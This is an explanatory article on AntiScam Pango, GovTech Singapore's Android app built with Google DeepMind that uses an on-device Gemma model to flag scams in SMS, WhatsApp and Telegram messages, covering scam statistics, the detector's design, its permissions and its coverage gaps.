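# The on-device scam detector built by GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind with Gemma

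## What was announced, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AntiScam Pango is an experimental Android app that checks incoming SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram messages for signs of fraud and warns the user when it finds them. The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) developed it with Google DeepMind and presented a beta (a public trial version) on 4 November 2026. The app analyses messages on the phone's own processor, so their text does not have to be sent to a server for checking.

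GovTech builds the state's digital services, including Singpass, the login that residents use for government websites and many private ones. It belongs to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, under Minister Josephine Teo. GovTech was working against scams long before Pango. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* credits it with a system that analyses more than 400,000 websites a day and disrupts over 20,000 malicious ones a month. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the large Gemini models and Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone may download and adapt.

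### From announcement to beta

The project became public on 14 October 2026, the second day of the Singapore International Cyber Week conference. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (JJ Geewax and Miguel de Andrés, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, presented a system that uses small Gemma models to catch scams in private chats with "zero cloud data egress", meaning that no data leaves the phone for a remote server. Teo's opening address to the conference that day covered AI-enabled scams and the threat that quantum computers pose to today's encryption, according to the summary in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Speeches*. The detector was part of a larger arrangement with Google. *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* (Siew, 2026) reported that Singapore was joining a Google programme that gives defenders AI tools for finding and repairing flaws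 in important computer systems.

*Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, gave a fuller account of the DeepMind post. It described a detector with two stages. A light program screens every message, and a specialised Gemma model examines a longer stretch of the conversation when the light program finds something suspicious. Google had not yet given detailed figures on accuracy or false alarms, and nobody outside the project knew which phones or messaging services the detector would cover.

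Three weeks later, GovTech presented the Pango beta at its STACK 2026 conference, and Android users could get it from the Google Play store, according to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026). The app is currently separate from ScamShield, the country's main anti-scam app. GovTech will explore combining them, according to Wong's *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (2026), but it has announced no timetable.

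The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) gives an earlier release date. In a 4 November article about Singapore's work with Google on the detector, it wrote that people in Singapore had been able to use the model since 14 October. Coverage from 14 October contradicts this. Siew wrote that GovTech was "now working with Google to develop" the model, CNA's headline, *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026), uses the same verb, and Punto Informatico stated that the public could not get it yet. A day later, in *GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind detail on-device Gemma scam detector*, Daws (2026) wrote that the partners "have developed" a system, but that doesn't mean they had released it. Posttoday probably mistook the date of DeepMind's post for a launch date, since its own article appeared on the day of the Pango beta.

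### How much Singapore loses to scams

Police in Singapore, a country of about six million people, recorded 16,821 scam cases and losses of about S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Cases fell 14.4% and losses fell 17.9% from the same months of 2025. In all of 2025, police counted 37,308 cases and S$913.1 million in losses, down from record losses of about S$1.11 billion in 2024. The decline began well before Pango existed, so a further fall in next year's totals would not be enough on its own to conclude that the app works.

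Most cases are small. The median loss in the first half of 2026 was S$1,350, while 4.7% of cases involved S$100,000 or more. The type of scam makes an enormous difference, as the police figures for 2025 show (the averages are simple divisions of losses by cases):

| Scam type, 2025 | Cases | Losses | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 5,462 | S$336.2 million | about S$61,600 |
| Impersonation of government officials | 3,363 | S$242.9 million | about S$72,200 |
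| Job | 5,575 | S$123.5 million | about S$22,200 |
| Phishing | 6,264 | S$39.9 million | about S$6,400 |
| E-commerce | 6,703 | S$16.7 million | about S$2,500 |

E-commerce fraud, where a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, accounted for the most cases but the smallest losses of the scam types listed here. Investment, job and impersonation scams usually need a longer exchange between scammer and victim, some of it by phone. Together, these three types made up 39% of the cases and 77% of the losses. A tool that recognised only drawn-out manipulation would therefore miss most scams, but could in principle still apply to those that cause most of the losses.

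The ranking of scams by losses changes from year to year. In the first half of 2026, investment scams (S$169.8 million) and impersonation of officials (S$90.8 million) still caused the largest losses, but losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or a senior manager, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. Pango does not check email, which is how this fraud arrives.

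In the first half of 2026, 27.6% of scam cases began on messaging platforms and 26.7% on social media, followed by online shopping platforms (11.2%) and phone calls (9.7%), according to the Singapore Police Force. Its annual brief for 2025 reports that 9,355 cases began on messaging platforms that year, 53.5% of them on WhatsApp and 37.9% on Telegram. Another 450 began by SMS. Pango's three channels, WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS, were therefore the starting point of roughly 9,000 cases, or 24% of that year's total.

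That share understates how many scams pass through a chat at some point, because the police count only the first contact. They describe investment frauds that start with an advertisement offering free tips. People who respond are invited to a WhatsApp group presented as a learning community, where scammers pose as mentors and satisfied members. The police would count such a case under the platform that carried the advertisement, even though the scammers persuaded the victim on WhatsApp.

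### Two figures that need a source

Posttoday also reported that scams had cost Singapore more than S$4 billion since 2019, and that 80% of those losses involved scammers who befriended and deceived their victims in conversation. It gave no source for either number.

The first claim is sound. Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024* (2025), a Straits Times report on the police's annual figures, puts losses from 2019 to 2024 at more than S$3.4 billion. Adding the S$913.1 million lost in 2025 brings the total above S$4.3 billion, and including the first half of 2026 brings it above S$4.7 billion. The police's yearly totals for 2021 to 2025 alone add up to S$3.97 billion.

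The 80% figure is less reliable. It probably comes from a police statistic on "self-effected transfers", in which the victim makes the payment and the scammer never takes control of the account. These made up 81.8% of reported scams in 2025 and 80.8% in the first half of 2026. But that is a share of cases, while Posttoday seems to mean a share of losses. The statistic also covers every victim who paid under a false belief, from someone who sent a deposit for Pokémon cards after two messages to someone whom a fake adviser courted for a month. It does show that stronger passwords and safer logins cannot stop most scams, because the account's owner approves the payment.

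### Why existing filters miss these scams

GovTech and DeepMind are targeting conversational scams, in which the scammer wins the victim's trust over a series of messages before asking for money or passwords. Punto Informatico gives the example of a false recruiter who chats with a job seeker for several days. The early messages could come from any recruiter, and the scammer asks for a "processing fee" to complete the hiring only once the two are on good terms. Google, as quoted in The Stack's *Google's anti-scam AI will analyse your texts and calls*, warns that such exchanges "can often appear initially harmless before evolving into harmful situations." A filter that judges each message on arrival, by its links or wording, has little evidence of a scam until the request for money, and even that request can look ordinary on its own. For this reason, Google had already given its Messages app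 a detector that keeps checking after the first messages, as it explained in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*.

Encryption adds a second difficulty. WhatsApp protects its chats with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and the recipient's devices read a message. The two phones exchange some public values, and each uses them to compute a secret key that is never sent over the network. The sender's phone scrambles the text with a key derived in this way, WhatsApp's server passes it on, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it. WhatsApp can still see which account wrote to which, when, and roughly how much, so it could detect an account that contacts a thousand strangers in an hour. But it can't distinguish a demand for a processing fee from a dinner invitation, because both reach its server as unreadable data. Siew says the reason for the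 project is that scanning in the cloud misses encrypted messages.

The argument applies fully only to WhatsApp. Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only in its optional "secret chats". Its ordinary chats are stored on its servers, where the company can read them but Singapore's government cannot. SMS has no end-to-end encryption, and network filters work on it at scale. Singapore's telecoms regulator and phone companies blocked around 40 million suspected scam SMS messages in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force. That may be partly why so few cases now begin by SMS, though scammers who want a long conversation have good reasons to prefer a chat app anyway.

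The other common defence is a list of known offenders. GovInsider's *Meet Singapore’s latest weapon against scams*, written in ScamShield's early days, describes it as blocking calls from numbers that users have reported or the police have listed. Such a list doesn't protect the first targets of a new number, because someone has to report the number before it can be blocked. Scammers can easily get new numbers. In the first half of 2026, the police disrupted 47,500 scam-related mobile lines and 37,500 WhatsApp lines, but scammers carried on with others.

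Scammers sometimes write from a number the recipient already knows. The Singapore Police Force recorded 391 cases in those six months in which scammers took over a WhatsApp account and messaged its owner's contacts, typically to ask for an emergency loan. No list of scam numbers would contain the friend's real number, so to catch these messages a detector has to look at what they ask for.

### What Gemma and the phone contribute

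A phone has to decrypt each WhatsApp message to show it to its owner, so Pango can read the text there without affecting the encryption between the two phones. According to the AntiScam Pango help page on permissions, it reads the preview text in new notifications.

The program that judges the text then has to fit on the phone. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how a language model responds to text. The biggest models need data-centre hardware, but the smallest versions of Gemma run on a phone. Because Google publishes Gemma's weights, an agency such as GovTech can modify the model and install it on people's phones instead of sending their messages to Google for analysis.

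The developers adapted Gemma by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They repeatedly show the model a text, compare its answer with the right one, and adjust the weights slightly to bring its answer closer. Gemma already handles language in general, so the examples only need to teach it what scams look like. Punto Informatico reports that the partners used anonymised fraud reports and information about local scam methods, but no private conversations of citizens. The local information is important because impersonation depends on local names. Siew says the model should learn to recognise when scammers pose as, for example, public institutions, banks and well-known figures in Singapore, and that its training will continue as scammers change their tactics.

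### The minister's argument

In the speech that Siew reports, Teo argued that Singapore can catch scams and keep chats private, which she summed up as "stronger protection while preserving privacy". If devices "can recognise signs of manipulation early", she said, people can avoid losing money or login details while their messages stay on their phones. *Governments alone cannot solve emerging cyber threats* (Ng, 2026) reports that she also said such threats need cooperation between the public and private sectors. For this project, Google has the model and makes Android, and the Singapore authorities have the scam reports.

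The argument is a good answer to the encryption problem. The obvious alternatives are to weaken the encryption or to route private chats through somebody's server, and either would expose everyone's messages in order to find a few criminals. But Teo's claim is conditional, and it depends heavily on the word "early". A fake recruiter's first days of chat may contain nothing a detector could find, and a warning is of little use after the victim has transferred the money. Punto Informatico pointed out in October that nobody yet knew at what stage of a conversation the system could raise an alert.

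The victim also has to believe the warning. Pango leaves the decision to the user and, as Radar Digital notes, does not block or delete messages. Some victims keep trusting the scammer even after the police have spoken to them. Since July 2025, a Singapore law has let the police order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. The Singapore Police Force says it had issued 12 of these orders by 1 February 2026.

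## How does the detector tell a scam from an ordinary chat?

A light first-stage filter screens every message and determines when the phone runs the fine-tuned Gemma model on a longer stretch of the conversation. If the model also finds signs of a scam, the phone shows a warning. Gemma can analyze the meaning of a whole conversation, which a simple filter can't, but running it on every message would drain the battery.

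### The first-stage filter

Punto Informatico and Posttoday describe the first stage as a light check that uses little power, but neither explains how it works. Such filters commonly use a points system. In an invented example, a message might get 1 point for offering a job, 1 for promising unusually high pay, 2 for asking for money and 1 for setting a deadline, and the phone would run Gemma on any message with 3 points or more. A real filter would use many more signs and learn their point values from examples, but it would still only add up numbers, which takes a phone almost no time or power.

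The test is crude, so a friend who writes "please pay me back for dinner by tonight" gets 3 points, the same as a scammer who demands a fee before midnight. That is acceptable in a first stage, because the filter only decides whether to run Gemma. A false trigger uses a few seconds of processing that the user never notices. A missed scam is much worse, because Gemma never checks it and the user gets no warning. The developers therefore have good reason to make the filter as sensitive as battery life allows.

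Google also uses a language model sparingly in its Chrome browser, where the model runs on the user's device to catch scam web pages. Chrome's security team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), says it limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes, runs it in the background so that browsing doesn't stall, and caps its use of the graphics processor. With a similar cap on a scam detector, a phone that used up its quota during a busy hour of group chats would have to delay or skip checking the next suspicious message. It is unclear whether the Singapore detector has a cap.

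### What Gemma looks for

The Gemma model checks for manipulation tactics, such as impersonation and unusual requests, rather than particular words or links, according to Punto Informatico. Posttoday also lists time pressure and requests for financial details or one-time passwords, the short codes that banks send to confirm a login or payment.

All of these signs also turn up in harmless chats. Parents write "call me now", and colleagues ask for bank details to pay someone back. A mismatch between the request and the person supposedly making it is usually what gives a scammer away. A real bank employee, for example, has no reason to ask for a customer's one-time password. Matching messages against a list of suspicious words can't reveal that mismatch, because it depends on who the sender claimed to be, perhaps two days earlier.

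Impersonation is the hardest sign to judge from text because Gemma cannot check who is writing. It can only detect when someone who claims to work for the tax office behaves in a way the tax office would not, so it must have learned how Singapore's institutions behave. This is a practical reason for the training on local data that Siew reports.

Urgency is easier to find, and scammers have trouble doing without it. In GovTech's interview *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* (2026), Jian Ming, a technical lead on the agency's anti-scam team, explains that scam websites create time pressure on purpose, to "short-circuit your critical thinking". Scammers do the same in chats, because a victim who has until tomorrow to pay may ask a relative about it first.

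A language model normally assigns probabilities to possible next words. Developers can train it to detect scams by making the next word after a conversation a verdict, such as "scam" or "safe". With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the phone would show a warning if the model gave "scam" a probability of 0.92. This is a standard technique, but GovTech and Google DeepMind may have used a different one.

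Any such threshold involves a trade-off, which Jian Ming calls the hardest part of his job. A system that flags too much raises false alarms and people stop trusting it, while one that flags too little lets real scams through. His team's system for blocking scam websites acts automatically when it is very confident and sends doubtful cases to human analysts. A detector for private chats can't send cases to analysts without showing them the chat, so the user has to settle the doubtful ones. Radar Digital reports that Pango's alerts give the reasons for the suspicion, which helps because the user can check a reason such as "This person says they are hiring you but is asking you for money."

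### The fake recruiter, day by day

Punto Informatico's example of the fake recruiter and the "processing fee" shows what each stage contributes. The table adds invented details to the example and uses the invented points from above.

| Day | What the recruiter writes | Filter's points | What Gemma would have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduces herself as a recruiter for a well-known delivery company and offers part-time work | 1 (job offer) | A single message that any recruiter might send |
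| 2 | Asks about experience and free hours, and chats about family | 0 | A friendly interview by text |
| 3 | Offers the job at S$60 an hour, with no formal interview | 2 (job offer, high pay) | An offer that came too easily and pays too well, which is suspicious but not conclusive |
| 4 | Asks for a S$150 "processing fee" by 6 pm to keep the place | 3 (money, deadline), so Gemma runs | An employer who wants money from a new employee, quickly, after an easy offer |
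| 5 | Once the victim has paid, asks for a S$900 "refundable deposit" by noon | 3 (money, deadline), so Gemma runs again | A second and larger demand from the same supposed employer |

On day 4 the filter reacts to one message, which is weak evidence by itself because a visa agent or a school might also ask for a processing fee with a deadline. The earlier messages make the evidence stronger, because they show that the person asking for money claimed to be offering a job. If Gemma flags the chat at this point, the warning arrives before the victim has paid anything. Even a warning on day 5 could save the S$900.

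No detector could have reliably warned the victim on the first two days, because a real recruiter might have sent the same messages. The phone might have warned them on day 3 if it ran Gemma at 2 points instead of 3, because the model would have examined the chat a day earlier. But Gemma would then also run on every message that asks for money, including a friend's request for S$12, and it would have to judge the recruiter on weaker evidence, since some real jobs also pay well and hire fast.

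A scammer who knew about the filter could try to stay below its threshold. On day 4 the recruiter might write that one small administrative step remains and that a colleague will explain it by phone. In the invented system that message gets no points, so Gemma never runs, although it might well have flagged the whole conversation as suspicious. The system could instead keep a running total of points for each chat. The recruiter's total would reach 3 on day 3, so Gemma would run before the day 4 message arrived. The total would have to fade with time, or every long-running chat between friends would eventually trigger the model. The system could also run Gemma once a day on all chats with new contacts, while the phone is charging. It is unclear whether the partners do either.

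The app has to save earlier messages and supply them again each time the model runs, because a language model keeps no memory of a conversation between runs. Pango appears to save them, since message text is both analysed and stored on the phone, according to GovTech's help page *How does the on-device AI work?* It is also unclear how many earlier messages the app supplies, which matters for slow scams. If it supplied only the last 20, the recruiter's introduction might be left out by day 4. Gemma would then be given a demand for a fee from someone whose role is unclear. Supplying more messages avoids this but takes more processing each time.

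Siew also reports a promise that analysing messages on the phone will be faster than sending them to a server. That is believable for short texts, since nothing travels over the network, but a phone's processor is much slower than a data centre's. A few seconds hardly matter in a scam that lasts four days. A more useful benefit is that scanning works without an internet connection, as GovTech explains in Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*.

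### What the two stages catch together

To find the share of scams that the whole detector catches, multiply the share that gets through the filter to Gemma by the share of those that Gemma flags. Take three invented figures:

- The filter passes 2% of all messages to Gemma.
- It passes 95% of scams, meaning that at least one message in the scam triggers it.
- Gemma flags 94% of the scams that reach it.

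Gemma then runs on about 20 of every 1,000 incoming messages. Out of 100 scams, 95 reach Gemma, and it flags about 89 of them (0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893). Of the 11 or so that the detector misses, 5 never reach Gemma and about 6 reach it but don't trigger an alert.

The example's figures were chosen to match the 89% accuracy that Posttoday reports, so the match is not evidence about the real system. Many other pairs would also give about 89%, such as 90% for the filter and 99% for Gemma.

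The filter saves a lot of battery. Suppose someone receives 200 messages a day and each run of Gemma keeps the processor busy for 5 seconds. Without the filter, the phone would spend 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, a day on scam detection. With it, Gemma would run only four times, for 20 seconds in total.

The second stage also cuts false alarms. Since scams are rare, nearly all of the 20 messages in every 1,000 that reach Gemma are harmless. If the filter issued warnings by itself, the user would get about 20 false alarms per 1,000 messages. If Gemma wrongly flagged 5% of those harmless messages, the user would get about one.

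Gemma can't catch scams that the filter misses, so in this example the detector would catch at most 95% of scams even if Gemma were perfect. Making the filter more sensitive might therefore help more than improving Gemma. If the filter passed 5% of messages and 99% of scams to Gemma, the detector would catch 93% of scams, but Gemma would run 50 times per 1,000 messages instead of 20.

The scams the filter misses are likely to be the subtle ones, with no early demand for money and no deadline, and in Singapore the slow scams tend to be the expensive ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 scams, 90 are simple frauds worth S$2,000 each and 10 are investment scams worth S$60,000 each. If the filter passes 99% of the simple frauds but only 60% of the investment scams to Gemma, it still passes 95% of all scams. If Gemma catches 94% of those, the detector catches 89% of all scams, but these account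 for only 65% of the money at stake. The share of scams caught could therefore greatly overstate how useful the detector is against the largest losses.

Developers would learn little about the whole detector by running Gemma alone on a collection of scam conversations, because the result would not account for scams that the filter would have stopped from reaching the model. A fair test has to run raw messages through the whole detector and count the warnings it produces.

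### Where the training examples come from

The partners chose to train the model on anonymised fraud reports and local scam methods, not on citizens' private chats. This is good for privacy but leaves a gap, because the model also needs examples of ordinary chats to tell them from scams. If it trained only on scams, it could get every training example right by always answering "scam".

The coverage of the project doesn't explain where the developers got their examples of ordinary chats. They could have used public collections of text messages, asked volunteers or staff to write some, or had a larger language model generate them. All three methods are common, but the examples they produce may not resemble how people in Singapore write to each other. Singaporeans mix English with words from Malay, Hokkien and other languages, and family members often send each other blunt requests for money.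 A model trained only on polite, standard English as its "safe" examples might flag such chats by mistake. The detector could also miss scams in other languages. Radar Digital reports that Pango mainly recognises scams written in English, which may reflect the language of the examples.

Fraud reports are biased toward the end of a scam. People report a scam once they have recognised it, often after losing money, and they are more likely to send the demand for payment than the four days of small talk before it. A model trained mostly on such reports would be better at recognising the end of a scam than the beginning. Information about local scam methods could partly make up for this. If investigators know that fake recruiters usually skip the interview and then ask for a fee, developers can write full sample conversations that follow this pattern.

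The partners plan continued training, and Pango has two possible sources of new material for it. Users can send a suspicious message to GovTech for review, and they can opt in to sharing aggregated information about the scam patterns the app detects, without the messages themselves. GovTech says it uses the aggregated information to refine its models. It mentions only the review of reported messages on its help page, though these would also be natural training examples.

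Both sources mostly contain scams that the app or the user has already noticed. A new kind of scam that fools both the app and the user would not appear in them until a victim went to the police, so police reports will remain important for retraining.

A retrained model also has to reach people's phones. GovTech's help page on the on-device AI describes a single download of the model, when the user installs the app. Later versions will presumably arrive through app updates, in which case a user who rarely updates the app would have a detector trained on older scams.

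### How developers fit a model to one task and to a phone

Two common methods would suit this project well: one reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, and the other makes the finished model smaller. It isn't known whether GovTech and DeepMind used either.

**Low-rank fine-tuning**, usually called LoRA, changes a model by training only a small number of new weights. A language model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For example, a matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them, whereas LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, so that the model uses W + BA. B has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,048 columns, so BA is the same size as W. Training adjusts only the numbers in A and B. There are 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 of these, less than 1% of the 4.2 million.

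The 8 in this example is the rank. When the model processes a word, A condenses the 2,048 numbers entering the matrix to 8, and B expands those 8 to 2,048 again. The correction at this point in the model can therefore depend on only eight features of its input. That can be enough because Gemma already handles English and needs only an adjustment towards one task. Learning a language from nothing would take far more. If 8 is too small, developers can choose 16 or 32 and train more numbers.

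LoRA would be especially useful for a detector that needs frequent retraining. At 2 bytes per number, A and B take up about 66 kilobytes, compared with 8.4 megabytes for W. When scammers adopt a new story, the developers could train new versions of A and B for each matrix and send those to phones instead of the whole model.

**Quantisation** shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Developers often keep weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each, so a model with 2 billion weights (also called parameters) needs 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 1 GB. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the program divides the weights into small groups and stores a step size for each, which adds a little to the memory needed. If the step size is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is rounded to 3 steps, or 0.06.

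These rounding errors are small and many cancel out, so a quantised model usually performs nearly as well as the original. The small loss in accuracy can still matter, because a subtle scam may differ only slightly from an ordinary chat, so developers should measure accuracy on the quantised model that people will run. Quantisation also saves time and power, because a phone has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every word the model produces, and smaller weights take less time to fetch.

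Some compression of this kind is almost necessary on an ordinary phone. Pango requires a phone with at least 6 GB of memory, according to Radar Digital, and Android and the user's other apps need much of that. A 4 GB model would leave too little for them, but a 1 GB model could fit.

The exact version and size of the Gemma model are unclear. The summary of Geewax and de Andrés's post mentions only "lightweight on-device Gemma models", and Daws is no more specific. If Pango runs the model on every phone it supports, the 6 GB memory requirement gives a rough upper limit on the model's size. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 12 billion parameters would fill all of that memory, so the real one probably has a few billion at most.

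### Does Pango run this detector?

Pango is very probably the October detector under its public name, but the evidence is indirect. GovTech and DeepMind developed both. On 14 October, an article in Tamil Murasu (2026), Singapore's Tamil-language newspaper, already described their project as an anti-scam app for Android. Posttoday's article on the Gemma detector appeared on the day of the Pango beta and lists the same three channels: WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS. It would be odd for the same partners to build two detectors for the same messages within a month. But Posttoday doesn't mention Pango, and Radar Digital's article and GovTech's help page on the on-device AI don't mention Gemma.

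It is harder to tell how the two stages relate to Pango's two settings, which GovTech describes in Pango's *Will the app slow down my phone or drain the battery?*, another of its help pages:

| | Standard Protection | Enhanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Full scanning | Adds sensitivity to subtler scams that avoid obvious keywords |
| Battery use | Minimal | Slightly more |
| Phones | Any supported phone | Newer phones with more memory |

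Standard Protection may consist of the filter alone, with Enhanced Protection adding Gemma. The wording suggests that Enhanced Protection is needed for scams that avoid obvious keywords, so Standard Protection presumably relies on keywords to some extent, as a simple filter would. Loading a language model would also explain why Enhanced Protection needs more memory.

The other possibility is that both settings use both stages, but Enhanced Protection has a larger Gemma model or a more sensitive filter. GovTech calls Standard Protection "full scanning", and a simple filter wouldn't need a phone with 6 GB of memory. The plural "models" in DeepMind's summary could also refer to a smaller and a larger version of Gemma. Google already varies its protection by phone. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, its Messages app uses a Gemini model on the latest flagship Android phones in the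 United States, Canada and Britain, where it is better at catching job-offer scams and romance scams that lead to fake investments.

The memory requirement makes the second explanation slightly more likely, but GovTech would have to confirm it. If Standard Protection has no Gemma stage, people with older phones don't get the analysis of whole conversations that DeepMind announced in October, and a fake recruiter who avoids words like "fee" could get past the app quite easily. An accuracy figure for the complete detector also wouldn't apply to these users.

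GovTech gives no battery measurements for either setting. But if the extra drain is as slight as GovTech says, Enhanced Protection is worth turning on for people whose phones support it, because fake recruiters and investment advisers are good at avoiding obvious keywords.

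## Which messages can the app read, and which does it miss?

Pango can check new SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram messages on an Android phone if their notifications contain the message text. It can't read older messages or the user's own replies, and it may miss messages that arrive while the user has the chat open. The app has no iPhone version and mainly recognises scams in English.

### How Pango reads an encrypted message

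Suppose the fake recruiter's demand for a "processing fee" arrives on WhatsApp:

1. The phone receives the message as unreadable data, and WhatsApp decrypts it with a key stored on the phone.
2. WhatsApp asks Android to show a notification with the sender's name and the text.
3. Android shows the notification and also passes it to any app that the user has allowed to use the notification listener, a built-in feature for reading notifications as they arrive.
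4. Pango takes the preview text from the notification and checks it for signs of a scam.

WhatsApp has already decrypted the message by step 2, so the encryption between the two phones stays intact. Pango gets roughly what a person would see by glancing at the screen as each message arrived.

According to the AntiScam Pango help page on permissions, the app can't open messaging apps, scroll through old chats or see anything the user sent or received before installing it. The app normally misses the user's later replies too, because a phone doesn't notify people of messages they have sent.

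### Can it follow a whole conversation?

To follow a slow scam like the fake recruiter's, Pango has to reconstruct the conversation from notifications, which contain only the other person's messages.

Missing the user's own messages is a modest problem, since the scammer usually writes the revealing parts, such as the false identity and the demand for money. It could still cause some false alarms. If a user asks a friend "Can you lend me $50 before six?" and the friend answers "OK, send me your bank details now", Pango reads only the answer, which looks like phishing.

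Messages that arrive in an open chat are a much bigger problem. GovTech warns in Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* that the app may not scan a message if the user is already reading the conversation when it arrives. Messaging apps usually show no notification for a chat that is on the screen. But scammers are often most persuasive in a live exchange, when the victim is replying within seconds and has no time to think. Pango can check the recruiter's request for the fee if it arrives while the victim's phone is in a pocket, but may never receive the request if it comes in the middle of a chat.

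The number of scams Pango misses this way depends on whether the revealing messages arrive together. Suppose a scam contains four messages that would each reveal it, each with a 50% chance of arriving while the chat is open. If those chances were independent, Pango would miss all four in about 6% of scams (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the scammer always sent all four together, Pango would miss them all in 50% of scams. A demand, a deadline and an account number tend to arrive together, so 6% is probably too low.

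Someone who installs Pango halfway through a scam also gets less protection, because the app assesses the demand for money without the earlier messages.

Google's Messages app avoids most of these problems because its scam detector is built into the app that holds the conversation. Only Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could do the same for WhatsApp.

### Which permissions does it need?

Pango can't protect the user without two permissions. It needs access to the notification listener to read messages, and permission to send notifications so it can show warnings. Users can withdraw either permission in the phone's settings, and they can also turn off scanning separately for SMS, WhatsApp or Telegram.

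Three more permissions are optional, as GovTech explains in Pango's *What are the optional permissions*:

- **Display over other apps** puts a warning on top of whatever the user is doing, so that it doesn't get lost among other notifications.
- **Contact access** lets Pango distinguish saved contacts from strangers, which reduces unnecessary alerts.
- **Analytics** turns on the sharing of aggregated scam patterns with GovTech.

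Displaying over other apps is probably the most useful of the three. When a victim switches from WhatsApp to a banking app to make a payment, the chat is no longer on the screen, so the scammer's next message produces a notification that Pango can check. With this permission, the warning could appear over the banking app just before the transfer. This won't always work. Android lets an app hide such overlays, and banks have a good reason to do so, since malware uses overlays to imitate login screens.

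Contact access may cause Pango to warn users later, or not at all, about a scammer whose number they have saved. GovTech states in Pango's *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?* that the app still checks messages from saved contacts for suspicious wording and links, because a scammer may have taken over a friend's account. But if the permission reduces alerts, Pango must treat contacts and strangers differently in some way, though it is unclear how differently. This could affect a victim who has chatted with a "recruiter" for four days and may well have saved her number.

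Notification access is a sensitive permission because a malicious app could use it to read one-time passwords from a bank's messages. When Google announced a fraud protection pilot in Singapore, PhoneArena's *Google tests real-time app scanning to protect Android users from financial fraud* reported that it would look for four permissions that fraudsters often abuse and block certain apps that people tried to install from browsers, messaging apps or file managers. *Google is getting serious about Android's phishing problems* lists the four permissions as notification access, reading SMS, receiving SMS and using Android's accessibility features. The protection has since stopped more than 3.3 million attempts to install potentially malicious apps on over 770,000 devices, according to Siew.

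The block doesn't affect Pango when people install it from the Google Play store. But scammers could send out a fake copy under the same name, so installing Pango from a link in a chat is unsafe. The fake app's request to read notifications would not look odd, because the real one is known to need that access. Scammers in Singapore already pose as officials to get malware onto older people's Android phones. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Malware-Enabled Scams On Android Devices Targeting Senior Citizens* (2026) reports at least eight such cases between 1 April and mid-June, with losses of at least S$69,000.

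### What else does it miss?

GovTech confirms the first four gaps in the table. The others are inferences from how notifications work.

| Message | Does Pango check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a muted chat | Possibly not | It may not produce a notification |
| In a chat already open on the screen | Possibly not | It may not produce a notification |
| In Messenger, Instagram, WeChat, LINE, Signal or another app | No | Pango scans only SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram |
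| On an iPhone | No | Pango can't read notifications there |
| In a chat whose previews the user has hidden | Probably not | The notification doesn't contain the text |
| Photo or voice message | Probably only a caption, if there is one | The preview text is just a label such as "Photo" |
| Very long message | Possibly only the beginning | The notification may cut off the rest |
| Phone call or WhatsApp call | No | A notification shows who is calling, not what they say |

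Muted chats matter most for investment scams that run through WhatsApp groups. People tend to mute groups that get a hundred messages a day, but they can still open them when they want a tip.

Pango could also miss important evidence in photos. A scammer can send a screenshot of false trading profits, a forged police letter or a QR code for a payment, and Pango would probably detect only that a photo had arrived. A scammer who knew this could put the whole demand in an image. A scammer could also put the request for money after several paragraphs of harmless text, though it is unclear how much of a long message Pango receives. The messaging app controls how much text goes into the notification, which may be more than the few lines visible on the screen.

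The app reads only three channels, but few scams begin on the messaging apps it leaves out. In 2025, only about 800 cases, or roughly 2% of the year's total, began on messaging platforms other than WhatsApp and Telegram, according to police figures.

In Pango's *Will you add more apps?*, GovTech says it is considering more apps and will choose them by "where scams are actually reaching people". By that standard, Instagram and Facebook's Messenger are good candidates, since almost as many cases now begin on social media as on messaging platforms. But some social media cases begin with an advertisement or a public post, which Pango couldn't check because it reads only message notifications.

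Calls are harder to add because the detector would need to process speech. About 1,600 cases in the first half of 2026 began with a phone call, and other scams move to a call later. Google has a separate tool that analyses calls on the phone, but in Singapore it works only on the Pixel 9 and later Pixel phones, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*.

### Why is there no iPhone version?

Apple's iOS has no equivalent of the notification listener, so an iPhone app can't read the text of another app's notifications. GovTech cites this limit on its Pango help page about iPhones and says its team is researching other ways to bring the app to iOS.

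Having users copy suspicious messages into the app themselves would be much less useful, because it would help only people who already suspected something. A victim who trusts the recruiter has no reason to check her messages.

iPhone owners can use ScamShield in the meantime. According to its help page on what the app does, ScamShield moves scam SMS messages to the iPhone's junk folder and blocks calls from known scam numbers. But it doesn't filter WhatsApp or Telegram chats, so iPhone owners have no equivalent of Pango for the two platforms where most of the messaging scams begin.

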